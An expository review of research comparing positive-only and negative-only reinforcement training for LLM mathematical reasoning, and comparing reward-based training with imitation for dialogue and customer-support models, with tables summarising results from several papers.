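Lowering the probability of bad replies can backfire, as it did when DPO made models refuse fewer unsafe prompts. To see what training on bad replies adds, researchers train one copy of a model only on its good samples, another only on its bad ones, and a third on both. Nearly all of these comparisons use mathematics problems, because a program can identify the bad samples.

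### Splitting the policy gradient

With a reward of +1 for good replies and −1 for bad ones, the expected reward is the difference between two sums:

$$J = \sum_{y \text{ good}} \pi(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{y \text{ bad}} \pi(y \mid x)$$

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trains on each sum separately. Positive sample reinforcement, or positive-only training, raises the probability of the good samples and ignores the bad ones, which amounts to filtered SFT with fresh samples. Negative sample reinforcement, or negative-only training, lowers the probability of the bad samples and ignores the good ones.

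Suppose the support-chat model samples reply B, which asks for the account number again. One negative-only step of size 1 has this effect:

| Reply | Before | Change in logit | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks for name and email | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.44 |
| B: asks for account number again | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.44 |
| C: irrelevant | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.12 |

DPO lowers the probability of a rejected reply in the same way. A gains more than C only because A already had a higher probability. If A had started at 0.001 and C at 0.399, the same step would have raised C to 0.60 and left A at 0.001.

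Positive-only and negative-only training push the model in the same direction on average. Positive-only training scores good replies 1 and bad replies 0, while negative-only training scores them 0 and −1. These scores differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect the average gradient.

Any difference between positive-only and negative-only training must therefore come from working with limited samples, from reusing them for several updates, or from details such as clipping. Sampling noise alone could matter a lot. If the model already answers a prompt well 95% of the time, positive-only training still updates on 95% of the samples. With many samples those updates would nearly cancel, but with eight they don't. The good answers that happen to be sampled become more likely relative to other good answers, and the model then samples them more often. Negative-only training updates on only the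 remaining 5%, so it has far fewer chances to accidentally narrow the range of answers the model gives.

### Training on mistakes alone

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, sampling eight solutions to each. They compared positive-only and negative-only training with PPO and GRPO, testing the models on new MATH problems and two sets of competition problems, AIME 2025 and AMC23.

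Their measure was Pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of *k* sampled answers solves. If a model solves a problem in *c* out of *n* attempts, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A problem that the model answers correctly once in 256 attempts counts as only 0.4% solved in Pass@1 but as fully solved in Pass@256. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably the model solves problems, and Pass@256 measures how many it can solve at all. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent.

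| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 | AMC23, Pass@1 | AMC23, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
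| Both, good weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Negative-only training never rewarded a correct answer, yet it brought Pass@1 on MATH to within a point of PPO and GRPO. At Pass@256 it matched or beat the untrained model on all three tests (MATH, AMC23 and AIME 2025), while PPO fell below the untrained model on all three and GRPO on two. Positive-only training had the best Pass@1 on AMC23 and AIME 2025, but it fell below the untrained model at 4 attempts on MATH, 8 on AMC23 and 16 on AIME 2025, although the two were almost level on AIME at 64 and 128 attempts.

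Some of these gaps are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the negative-only model's lead over the untrained one at Pass@256 amounts to two problems. The 5.7 points that positive-only training lost on MATH are firmer evidence. PPO and GRPO were also at a slight disadvantage because they were trained with a small KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues removed it from the positive-only and negative-only runs, which did better without it.

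The contrast was sharper with Qwen3-4B. This model has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off, so it was capable of much better than it did in its ordinary answers. Negative-only training raised its Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% it scores in thinking mode. Positive-only training did not improve the model and made it clearly worse on MATH and AMC23. Zhu and colleagues conclude that rewarding a model's successes strengthens whatever it already does most, even if it is capable of a better approach.

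### Why penalizing mistakes can preserve variety

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, entropy stayed close to the untrained model's level under negative-only training and dropped quickly under positive-only training. Entropy under PPO and GRPO was between the two.

The support chat shows the same pattern. Its three replies start with an entropy of 0.90. Two steps that raise A's probability bring it to 0.74 and cut the entropy to 0.72. Two steps that lower B's probability instead bring A to 0.64 and leave the entropy at 0.89, because C also keeps its share.

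Zhu and colleagues also point out that the negative update hardly changes tokens the model is nearly certain of. A common word with a probability of 0.99 loses only 0.01 from its logit when it appears in a wrong answer, so the model keeps its grammar. They also say the updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

Developers sometimes add an entropy bonus to the training objective to keep entropy high, but Zhu and colleagues' appendix shows that this is less selective than penalizing bad replies. In the support chat, the bonus would lower B's logit by 0.23 and raise A's by 0.09 and C's by 0.14. C, the irrelevant reply, gains more than A, the good one, because C is the least probable.

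But penalizing a mistake doesn't always raise entropy. If the model samples C instead of B, a step against C moves most of the freed probability to B, and entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.69. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found this pattern in real training. Entropy rose when they gave more weight to high-probability tokens in wrong answers, and fell when they gave more weight to low-probability ones. In correct answers, the effects were reversed.

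Tang and colleagues found that positive-only training made answers shorter and negative-only training made them longer. They also compared short word sequences in new answers with those in earlier ones. Positive-only training led to the most reuse of sequences from earlier correct answers, while negative-only training led to the most new sequences.

### Where training on mistakes fails

Zhu and colleagues report that performance starts to decline after hundreds of steps of negative-only training. Their remedy, Weighted-REINFORCE (last row of the table above), trains on both correct and incorrect answers but multiplies the reward for correct ones by 0.1. It didn't show the same decline.

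Tang and colleagues ran a broader test in December 2025, training three models for 300 steps each. On all three, training on only positive or only negative samples did worse than training on both with DAPO, the GRPO variant with a higher upper clipping limit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved with either kind alone, and negative-only training matched DAPO at Pass@32. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason by imitating a larger model, got worse with either kind alone.

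Qwen3-8B-Base, which had only been pre-trained, failed differently under each kind of training. Under positive-only training, it learned to guess answers without working them out. Its reward dropped sharply and then recovered, but its performance on most test problems got worse. Under negative-only training, its reward rose and fell without lasting progress, and the model eventually wrote garbled text. Tang and colleagues explain that each update moved probability away from likely tokens, until irrelevant ones became likely enough to appear. Negative-only training has no mechanism for raising the probability of sensible tokens again.

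They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both correct and wrong answers, changing the weight of one kind at a time by factors from 0.2 to 5. The course of training depended on the ratio between the weights and hardly at all on their absolute size. Validation results were best when correct answers had half the weight of wrong ones.

In *Mirage or Method?* (August 2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues had already tied the success of negative-only training to how good the model is at the task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on SynLogic, a set of artificial puzzles.

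| Model and test | Before | Both kinds | Negative-only | Positive-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |

Qwen already had some skill in mathematics, where negative-only training worked nearly as well as training on both kinds of sample. On the puzzles, which both models almost always got wrong, negative-only training produced no gains, while positive-only training produced large ones. Wu and colleagues found that entropy stayed high in the failed puzzle runs too, so variety alone didn't lead the model to correct answers.

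The Llama result on mathematics fits this pattern less well. Wu and colleagues class the model as weak at mathematics, yet negative-only training raised its MATH500 score by 4.4 points, slightly more than positive-only training did. A model's success rate before training is therefore only a rough guide to how much negative-only training will help.

### How the results fit together

When a mistake loses probability, other replies gain it, and differences in which replies gain it explain much of the disagreement. If the model already gives good answers a fairly high probability, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B does in mathematics, much of the lost probability goes to them. On SynLogic, it goes to other wrong answers. If every reply the model can give is wrong, the updates cancel out on average and leave only noise.

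How GRPO and DAPO calculate advantages probably adds to the problem on hard tasks. In a group of eight answers with one success, the success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. On average, the seven failures together push the model towards correct answers only a seventh as strongly as the one success does. Wu and colleagues left out either the successes or the failures and kept the other DAPO settings. If they also kept DAPO's advantages, their negative-only runs on the puzzles used a weaker part of the update than their positive-only runs.

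Longer and more aggressive training also makes a collapse more likely. Zhu and colleagues made about four updates on each batch of samples, and Tang and colleagues made 16. Updating many times on the same batch can destabilize training even when the model learns from both positive and negative samples. Tang and colleagues also found that negative samples widen the mismatch between the probabilities that the sampling software and the training software compute.

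Results still conflict for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which deteriorated in Tang and colleagues' experiment. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained the same model and found that negative-only training worked about as well as training on both kinds of sample. On AIME 2024, the model scored 55.3% before training, 54.9% after negative-only training, 54.4% after training on both, and 49.2% after positive-only training. On four tests outside the training material, negative-only training and training on both each raised the average score from 59.8% to 64.7%.

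Mu and colleagues calculated each advantage from the whole group and only then removed the correct answers. A group with no correct answer therefore had no effect, and a failure on a hard problem had little. The losses used by Tang and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues penalize every failure equally, so most of the penalty falls on the hardest problems, where the model has few good alternatives. Mu and colleagues also selected the checkpoint with the best validation score, which can hide a later collapse. No experiment has changed these settings one at a time on this model, so it's hard to know which matters most.

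Mu and colleagues' longest runs suggest that collapse is avoidable. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mistakes alone for roughly 1,700 to 1,900 steps. It averaged 49.0% over ten tests, some with distracting text added to the prompt, compared with 47.5% for a version trained on both kinds of sample throughout. A third version, trained only on mistakes in the first two stages and on both kinds of sample in the last, had the highest average, 49.6%. The mistakes-only version's advantage over the version trained on both throughout came mostly from the tests with distracting text and from one set of science questions. The two were almost equal on AIME 2024.

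GRPO divides each answer's loss by the answer's length, which could have favoured one side in these comparisons. Mu and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on the 1.5-billion-parameter model without this division and found the same overall pattern.

### Which bad replies help

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) sorted training methods by whether the model trains on replies it has just sampled and whether training ever makes a reply less likely (a "negative gradient"). Shenfeld and colleagues later compared much the same two features.

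In tests ranging from toy problems to public preference datasets, Tajwar and colleagues found that each of the two features helped and that their benefits added up. Both mattered most when the starting model rarely gave the best replies. When it already gave them often, SFT on the preferred replies could be enough. Their explanation is that SFT spreads probability across all the good replies, while the other methods quickly concentrate it on some of them. This reduces variety, which fits the drop in entropy that Zhu and colleagues saw under PPO and GRPO.

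The methods in Tajwar and colleagues' study raise the probability of good replies as well as lowering that of bad ones, so this result need not contradict Wu and colleagues, who found mistakes useless on tasks where the model rarely succeeds. On MATH500, Qwen scored only 0.7 points higher when trained on both good and bad replies than when trained on good ones alone (71.0% against 70.3%). On SynLogic the difference was 17.8 points (42.6% against 24.8%). Bad replies therefore added most on a task where they achieved nothing by themselves. This is probably because rewarding the rare successes first makes correct answers more probable, and those answers can then gain probability when training penalizes a mistake. Part of the difference may also come from having more samples in each update.

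The quality of the bad replies also matters. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn more from convincing mistakes than from obvious ones. They trained a separate model with a reversed reward, which was highest for solutions that followed the required format and looked well reasoned but ended in a wrong answer. They then used DPO to further train models that had already had RL, with each model's own correct solutions as the chosen replies and the convincing wrong ones as the rejected replies. The table shows average scores over seven tests, five of them in mathematics.

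| Model | RL only | RL, then DPO with ordinary mistakes | RL, then DPO with convincing mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

Training on the convincing mistakes improved on RL by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, which is too little to prove much. The paper's headline gain of 2.03 points matches the lead over a weaker method, SFT on wrong solutions. Ordinary mistakes had a larger effect, at least on the 3-billion-parameter model, which lost almost 4 points. An AI annotator found mostly faulty logic in the ordinary mistakes, while the convincing ones more often contained a wrong fact or theorem in an otherwise coherent argument. A model that already avoids obvious errors probably has little to learn from them, as Chen and colleagues found with their counselling models.

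Di and colleagues also tried dropping the requirement that rejected solutions be wrong, so DPO could penalize correct ones. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, without the RL stage, its average on the mathematics tests fell from 33.3% to 27.0%. With the requirement in place, it rose to 34.5%. Penalizing good replies is a serious concern for chat, where raters mislabel them far more often than a program misjudges a mathematical answer. Convincing bad replies are also harder for raters to recognize, and pairs that are too alike can cause likelihood displacement.

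Within a wrong answer, some tokens are more useful to penalize than others. A3PO, a method Tang and colleagues based on their finding about token probabilities, starts by doubling the weight of the most probable fifth of tokens in wrong answers and the least probable fifth in correct ones, then returns to normal weights by step 200. Qwen3-8B-Base trained this way averaged 53.2% on three mathematics tests, compared with 50.8% without the extra weight on wrong answers and 48.3% with no extra weights. These scores are somewhat inflated because the team used the test benchmarks to pick each method's best checkpoint.

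### Evidence from outside mathematics

A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is of no use as a reply to imitate, but a mediocre chat reply may be worth keeping if the alternatives are worse. In dialogue, Sodhi and colleagues found only a small difference between discarding weak replies and keeping them under a low-score label, but neither method trains the model to make weak replies less likely.

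*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short factual questions to be answered without reasoning. One method repeatedly sampled answers and ran SFT on the correct ones. The other, GRPO, also makes wrong answers less likely. The scores below, in per cent, are for Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google.

| Model | Before | Correct answers only | GRPO |
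|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 36.7 | 46.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8 | 25.3 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 27.0 | 34.1 |

The wrong answers may not account for all of GRPO's lead of 7 to 12 points, because GRPO also gives extra weight to rare successes. Those successes mattered a great deal, since training only on the roughly 18% of questions that had no correct answer among 128 samples before training recovered about 83% of the full gain. DPO on fixed pairs, which also lowers the probability of wrong answers, improved on the untrained models by at most 1.5 points. This supports Tajwar and colleagues' view that negative gradients work better on the model's own fresh samples.

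*EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test for open-ended answers, which no program can mark right or wrong. It trained Qwen3-8B to answer patients' medical questions in Chinese. The reward combined a format check, word overlap with a reference answer, a relevance score from another model, and an AI judge's assessment of the reasoning. The team sampled four answers to each question and counted those below the group's average reward as negative. A good answer can count as negative if the other three are better.

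The team tested the models on RJUA, which contains urology questions, and CMD, which covers medicine more widely. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Test | Training | Word overlap | Relevance | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RJUA | Both kinds (GRPO) | 0.312 | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| RJUA | Positive-only | 0.293 | 0.940 | 0.738 |
| RJUA | Negative-only | 0.327 | 0.971 | 0.702 |
| CMD | Both kinds (GRPO) | 0.186 | 0.783 | 0.649 |
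| CMD | Positive-only | 0.147 | 0.688 | 0.783 |
| CMD | Negative-only | 0.194 | 0.792 | 0.544 |

Negative-only training produced the answers closest to the reference wording, but the AI judge ranked them lowest. On CMD, the judge strongly preferred the positive-only model. Zeng and colleagues instructed the judge to consider medical accuracy, completeness, safety, reasoning and clarity, which are closer to what a patient needs than word overlap is. If human raters agreed with the judge, the case for negative-only training would be much weaker in open-ended chat than in mathematics. The evidence so far comes from one model, two datasets and one AI judge.

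The effects on entropy and length did carry over from mathematics. Positive-only training lowered entropy and shortened the answers, while negative-only training raised entropy and lengthened them. On RJUA, entropy eventually collapsed under both GRPO and positive-only training, but it grew uncontrollably under negative-only training.

Zeng and colleagues also varied the relative weights of positive and negative samples. On RJUA, overlap and relevance were highest when negative samples had five times the weight, but on CMD no ratio was clearly best. They didn't report judged quality for these runs. Their method, EAPO, lowers the weight of positive samples when entropy falls during training and raises it when entropy rises. EAPO kept entropy steadier, but on RJUA its average score for overlap and relevance was 0.664, barely above the 0.662 from training on negative samples alone.

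## Dialogue experiments that compare reward with imitation

Researchers who test rewards in dialogue first have to decide what makes a reply good. They have rewarded models for staying close to a human agent's reply, completing bookings, writing replies that raters prefer, and leaving a good impression over a whole conversation. How much a reward adds to imitation depends heavily on this choice. It also depends on the baseline, because few dialogue studies give the imitation model the same data and training as the reward-trained model.

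### Rewarding closeness to a human reply

Sodhi and colleagues ran an early test on three sets of conversations. ABCD has over 10,000 retail customer-service chats, MultiWOZ 2.2 has over 10,000 conversations about hotels, trains, restaurants and other services, and TaskMaster-3 has 23,789 about cinema tickets. For each set, the team trained a model with SFT, had it write five replies at each point where the human agent had replied, and added the agent's real reply as a sixth.

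They then scored every reply with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts using a language model's internal representations, so a paraphrase can still score well. A reply counted as good and got a reward of 1 if its similarity to the human reply was at least 0.6, and otherwise got 0. The team chose this threshold by judging which replies were close enough in meaning. They continued training the SFT model on the scored replies in several ways.

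The average reward in the table is the share of new replies on ABCD that passed the threshold. The continued training used 80% of the scored data.

| Training | 82 million parameters | 355 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.276 | 0.278 |
| SFT, then more SFT on all six replies | 0.285 | 0.309 |
| SFT, then more SFT on good replies only | 0.307 | 0.331 |
| SFT, then return conditioning | 0.321 | 0.334 |

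Return conditioning, which also trains on the bad replies, gained 0.045 over SFT with the smaller model and 0.056 with the larger one. Training on good replies alone achieved about 70% of that gain with the smaller model and 95% with the larger, so the bad replies added little.

Training on all six replies (second row) involves no judgement of quality, yet it accounts for more than half of the larger model's gain. Extra training on human replies doesn't seem to explain this, because continuing to train on those alone barely changed performance. The model trained on all six replies is the fairer baseline, since it had the same data and the same extra stage of training as the models trained with the reward. Against that baseline, the best use of the reward adds 0.036 with the smaller model and 0.025 with the larger.

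Keeping the bad replies helped more when data was scarce. With 20% of the scored data, the smaller model scored 0.018 higher on ABCD and 0.020 higher on MultiWOZ with return conditioning than with good replies alone. With 80%, the lead on ABCD shrank to 0.014, and on MultiWOZ training on good replies alone was ahead by 0.008. The pattern didn't hold on TaskMaster-3, where the lead was small with either amount of data, and with 20% both methods scored below plain SFT.

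The paper says that PPO performs better than SFT, but on ABCD PPO's reward was slightly lower (0.274 against 0.276). PPO scored slightly higher than SFT on four other measures of similarity on that dataset, and its reward was higher on MultiWOZ (0.147 against 0.130) and TaskMaster-3 (0.452 against 0.446). It trailed return conditioning on all three datasets. These results are weak evidence against training on fresh samples in general, because PPO's reward on ABCD ranged from 0.259 to 0.279 depending on the strength of the KL penalty, which is a larger difference than its gap to SFT. Also, Quark, which repeats return conditioning on newly sampled replies, overtook the version with fixed data by its fifth pass.

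The team used ILQL to choose among replies that the SFT model had already written. On ABCD, the replies chosen with ILQL scored 0.285, compared with 0.251 for those chosen using the SFT model's probabilities. On TaskMaster-3, choosing with return conditioning scored slightly higher than ILQL, at 0.442 compared with 0.439.

Five people also rated replies from the smaller models on 100 ABCD examples. They scored each reply from 1 to 3 for similarity to the human reply and from 1 to 3 for relevance to the conversation.

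| Training | Similarity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.98 | 2.62 |
| Good replies only | 2.27 | 2.78 |
| Return conditioning | 2.36 | 2.85 |

Both methods beat SFT by more than chance would explain. The paper doesn't test whether the small difference between them could be due to chance, and only one person rated each example. Similarity rose more than relevance, as one would expect from a reward for closeness to a human reply. Training on this reward is still imitation, but of the agent's meaning instead of the exact wording.

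### Rewarding a completed task

A reward based on the outcome of the conversation can favour a reply that no human agent gave. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, tried such a reward on MultiWOZ 2.0, an earlier version of the same booking conversations. They trained a reward model to rank whole conversations by an automatic score, which combines how often the system offers something suitable, how often it answers every request, and how much its wording overlaps with the human agent's.

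This experiment kept the design of MinTL, an existing SFT system, but changed how it learns to write replies. In the simplest version, the model still imitates the human replies, but replies with a higher predicted reward count for more in the loss. The share of conversations in which the system made a suitable offer rose from 84.9% to 92.8%, and the share in which it answered every request rose from 74.9% to 84.3%. The system completed more tasks even though its word overlap with the human replies hardly changed, from 17.9 to 17.7.

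Adding a policy-gradient term, which lets the model also learn from replies it generates itself, raised the combined score only from 106.3 to 106.8, while MinTL scored 97.8. As in the ABCD experiment, most of the gain over MinTL came from choosing what to imitate. Feng and colleagues took MinTL's figures from its original paper instead of retraining it, and they trained their reward model to predict the same score they used for testing. Ten people rated replies at 50 points in the conversations, but the replies came only from the new system and two other reward-trained systems, so the ratings don't show whether people would prefer the new system to MinTL.

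The best recent evidence comes from live customer support. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions about a company's referral programme. They first checked 2,760 replies by human operators and found that about a quarter of the factual claims were not fully supported by the records available to the agent. Many of these claims came from customer data that only the operators could see. A model trained to imitate such replies learns to make claims that its records don't support.

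Removing the unsupported claims didn't make the replies good demonstrations. An agent trained with SFT on the rewritten replies addressed the customer's need in only 55.2% of test cases. An agent that imitated selected answers from GPT-5.5 did so in 80.4%, so the team used that agent as its SFT baseline.

They trained the rival with GRPO from the same 27-billion-parameter model, with the same tools and knowledge base. The core of its reward is

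$$p\,(0.3 + 0.7c)$$

where *p* is the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved evidence supports, and *c* measures how many of the operator's verified claims the answer covers. A fully supported answer that covers none of them earns 0.3, and one that covers all of them earns 1. If only half of its claims have support, even full coverage earns just 0.5. Further terms reward looking things up and penalize broken rules, missed requests and excessive length.

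For nine days, the company randomly assigned 19,118 customers to one of five systems. Professional assessors then checked for critical errors in conversations with the three agents the company had trained itself.

| System | Closed without an operator | Operator time per customer | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scripted bot | 63.3% | baseline | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | not reported |
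| SFT | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| GRPO, with template reward | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| GRPO, final version | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

Most of the automation came from imitation. The final GRPO agent closed only 2.2 percentage points more conversations than the SFT agent. Its larger advantage was accuracy. Assessors found unsupported claims in 0.6% of its answers, compared with 5.0% of the SFT agent's. The reward penalized unsupported claims, whereas SFT only showed the model answers that mostly avoided them. Closing a conversation doesn't always mean the problem was solved, and the trial covered one narrow subject in one language.

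The other GRPO agent did worse than imitation on automation. Its reward also gave credit for matching templates of how operators usually answer, which is close to what Sodhi and colleagues rewarded. In comparisons based on those templates, an AI judge that the team had calibrated against people preferred this agent's answers to the final agent's in 74.2% of the cases with a winner, but customers needed a human operator more often. Both GRPO agents used the same algorithm and starting model, so whether GRPO beat SFT depended on the content of the reward.

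Stoianov and colleagues also tried SFT followed by GRPO, the usual order in a training pipeline. On 500 earlier requests, a GPT-5.5 judge flagged 9.4% of the combined agent's answers as unsupported or against the rules, compared with 8.6% for GRPO alone and 13.6% for SFT alone. The starting model could already hold a conversation and use tools, so it probably needed demonstrations less than a base model would. However, the SFT agent addressed the customer's need most often, in 80.4% of these cases, compared with 74.2% for the combined agent and 71.5% for the GRPO agent.

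Adding preference training to SFT can also make a model less accurate. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026), a model trained with SFT predicted the next action in a support case with 76.0% accuracy. Further training with DPO reduced this to 70.0%, and APO, a related method, reduced it to 68.7%. Imitation suits this task well because each case has a single known action, so a demonstration contains the whole answer and there are no paraphrases to account for.

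### Rewarding what raters prefer

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known case of training on people's preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the rankings that trained the reward model, and 31,000 for PPO.

About 40 contractors produced the training data and judged the models' replies to prompts from customers whose requests weren't in that data. They ranked the original GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt, then SFT, then PPO. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, ranked the models similarly, so the models hadn't merely learned the preferences of the contractors who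 trained them.

The paper's most quoted result is that people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That GPT-3 had been through neither SFT nor PPO, so the comparison shows how much the two can help together, but not how much of the gain came from the reward rather than the demonstrations.

In the same paper, Ouyang and colleagues also ran SFT on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. The resulting models won only 29.8% and 26.8% of their comparisons with the SFT model trained on about 13,000 prompts. Those prompts resembled customers' requests, while the public collections contained many classification and short-answer tasks. Better-chosen demonstrations therefore improved the model about as much as PPO did.

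The SFT and PPO models shared an architecture and a starting point, but PPO had the benefit of far more human judgement. Contractors ranked between four and nine replies per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons for each of the 33,000 prompts. The SFT model used this information only indirectly, when the team selected the version that the reward model scored highest. PPO also took more computing: 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest model, against 4.9 for SFT and 3,640 for GPT-3's pre-training. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.)

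InstructGPT also provides limited evidence about conversation. Only 8.4% of the prompts in its ranking data were chat, compared with 45.6% that asked the model to write some text. During PPO training, each episode ended after a single rewarded reply, so the model never had to handle a user's response to it.

### Corrections compared with good and bad labels

Someone who gets a bad reply can reject it and also write the reply they wanted, which the model can then imitate. Xu and colleagues collected both kinds of feedback in the same conversations, which makes their comparison unusually direct. Paid crowdworkers asked two chatbots that could search the internet, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, for help with tasks such as finding healthy recipes. Each chatbot had about 3 billion parameters.

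The workers marked every reply as good or bad. For a bad one, they supplied a better search query, picked the search result the bot should have used, or wrote a better reply. The first round of training data had about 38,500 marked replies. About 19,900 were good, and about 6,600 came with a written correction. After training, crowdworkers held new conversations with the bots and marked the replies in the same way. The table shows the percentage they marked good.

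| Training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| SFT on corrected replies | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| SFT with corrections to each step | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Reranking, good and bad labels | 36.1 | 53.7 |
| DIRECTOR, good and bad labels | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| DIRECTOR, labels and corrections to each step | 47.0 | 59.1 |

Corrected replies helped BlenderBot 2 more than labels did, while labels helped SeeKeR more. One plausible reason is that BlenderBot 2 gave good replies only a third of the time before any feedback, compared with about half the time for SeeKeR. In the mathematics experiments, too, penalties for mistakes worked best for models that already had some skill at the task.

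For both bots, using labels and corrections together worked best. Adding labels to the step-by-step corrections added 5.0 points for BlenderBot 2 and 2.4 for SeeKeR. Labels alone helped less with the workers' overall ratings of the conversations, on a scale up to 5. BlenderBot 2's rating rose from 3.09 to 3.37 with corrected replies, but was 3.07 with DIRECTOR and 3.00 with reranking. Xu and colleagues also trained BlenderBot 2 to imitate its own highest-scoring replies. Its share of good replies rose to 36.4%, but its rating fell to 2.83.

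The methods used the same starting models and conversations but required different amounts of human effort, since writing a reply takes longer than marking one. The test conversations were also easier than real use, because when a worker wrote a better reply, the system continued as if the bot had given it, and it used corrected searches on the next turn. A bot therefore seldom had to recover from its own mistakes, which is where imitation should be weakest.

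### Rewarding the whole conversation

A conversation can be poor even when each reply looks fine. In *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression*, Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues (2025) tried to reward the impression left by the whole conversation. They used 1,600 Japanese conversations between people and a chatbot, each rated from 0 to 10 on 12 qualities such as empathy, consistency, trust and whether the person would want to talk to the chatbot again. After training on these ratings, a 7-billion-parameter model made predictions for new conversations that correlated with the actual ratings at 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.18 to 0.41 for GPT-3.5 working from instructions alone.

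They then took two Japanese chat models of the same size, calm and youri. For each quality, they trained one copy of each model with PPO and another with DPO. One person per quality compared 100 sets of replies from the original, PPO and DPO models. DPO improved the average ranking for the intended quality in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and quality. The rater also scored how natural each reply was, from 1 to 5. The table shows these scores averaged over the 12 qualities.

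| Chat model | Original | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm | 2.47 | 2.58 | 2.74 |
| youri | 2.08 | 1.80 | 2.04 |

Yoshida and colleagues' conclusion that their training makes replies more natural holds only for the calm model. With youri, PPO made replies less natural for 10 of the 12 qualities, and DPO made no clear difference. The scores are also low, because 2 on this scale means "unnatural" and 3 "somewhat undesirable". The reward model gave high rewards to dull replies such as "Yes" and "I think it's good", which may explain PPO's poor results.

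The comparison was with the original chat models, so it doesn't show whether more SFT on the same conversations would have worked as well. Each quality had only one rater, so small differences mean little.

*TurnWise* (2026) compares the two kinds of training more directly by adding artificial multi-turn conversations to a model's training, either as demonstrations for SFT or as preference pairs. On its test of multi-turn chat, SFT raised the score by up to 12.8 points and preference training by up to 9.2. These are each method's best results, so they don't show which method makes better use of the same data. SFT also lowered the model's scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Preference training left single-turn chat largely unaffected, and *TurnWise* recommends it for that reason, unless the developer has a strong model to write the demonstrations.

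Both of these studies trained models on existing conversations. A model can instead talk to a simulated user during training and receive a reward for the entire exchange. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did this with a 3-billion-parameter assistant already trained for chat. They used GRPO, with two AI judges scoring each conversation of up to five turns, and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was an ordinary chat model prompted to act like a person. The other was the same model after SFT on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

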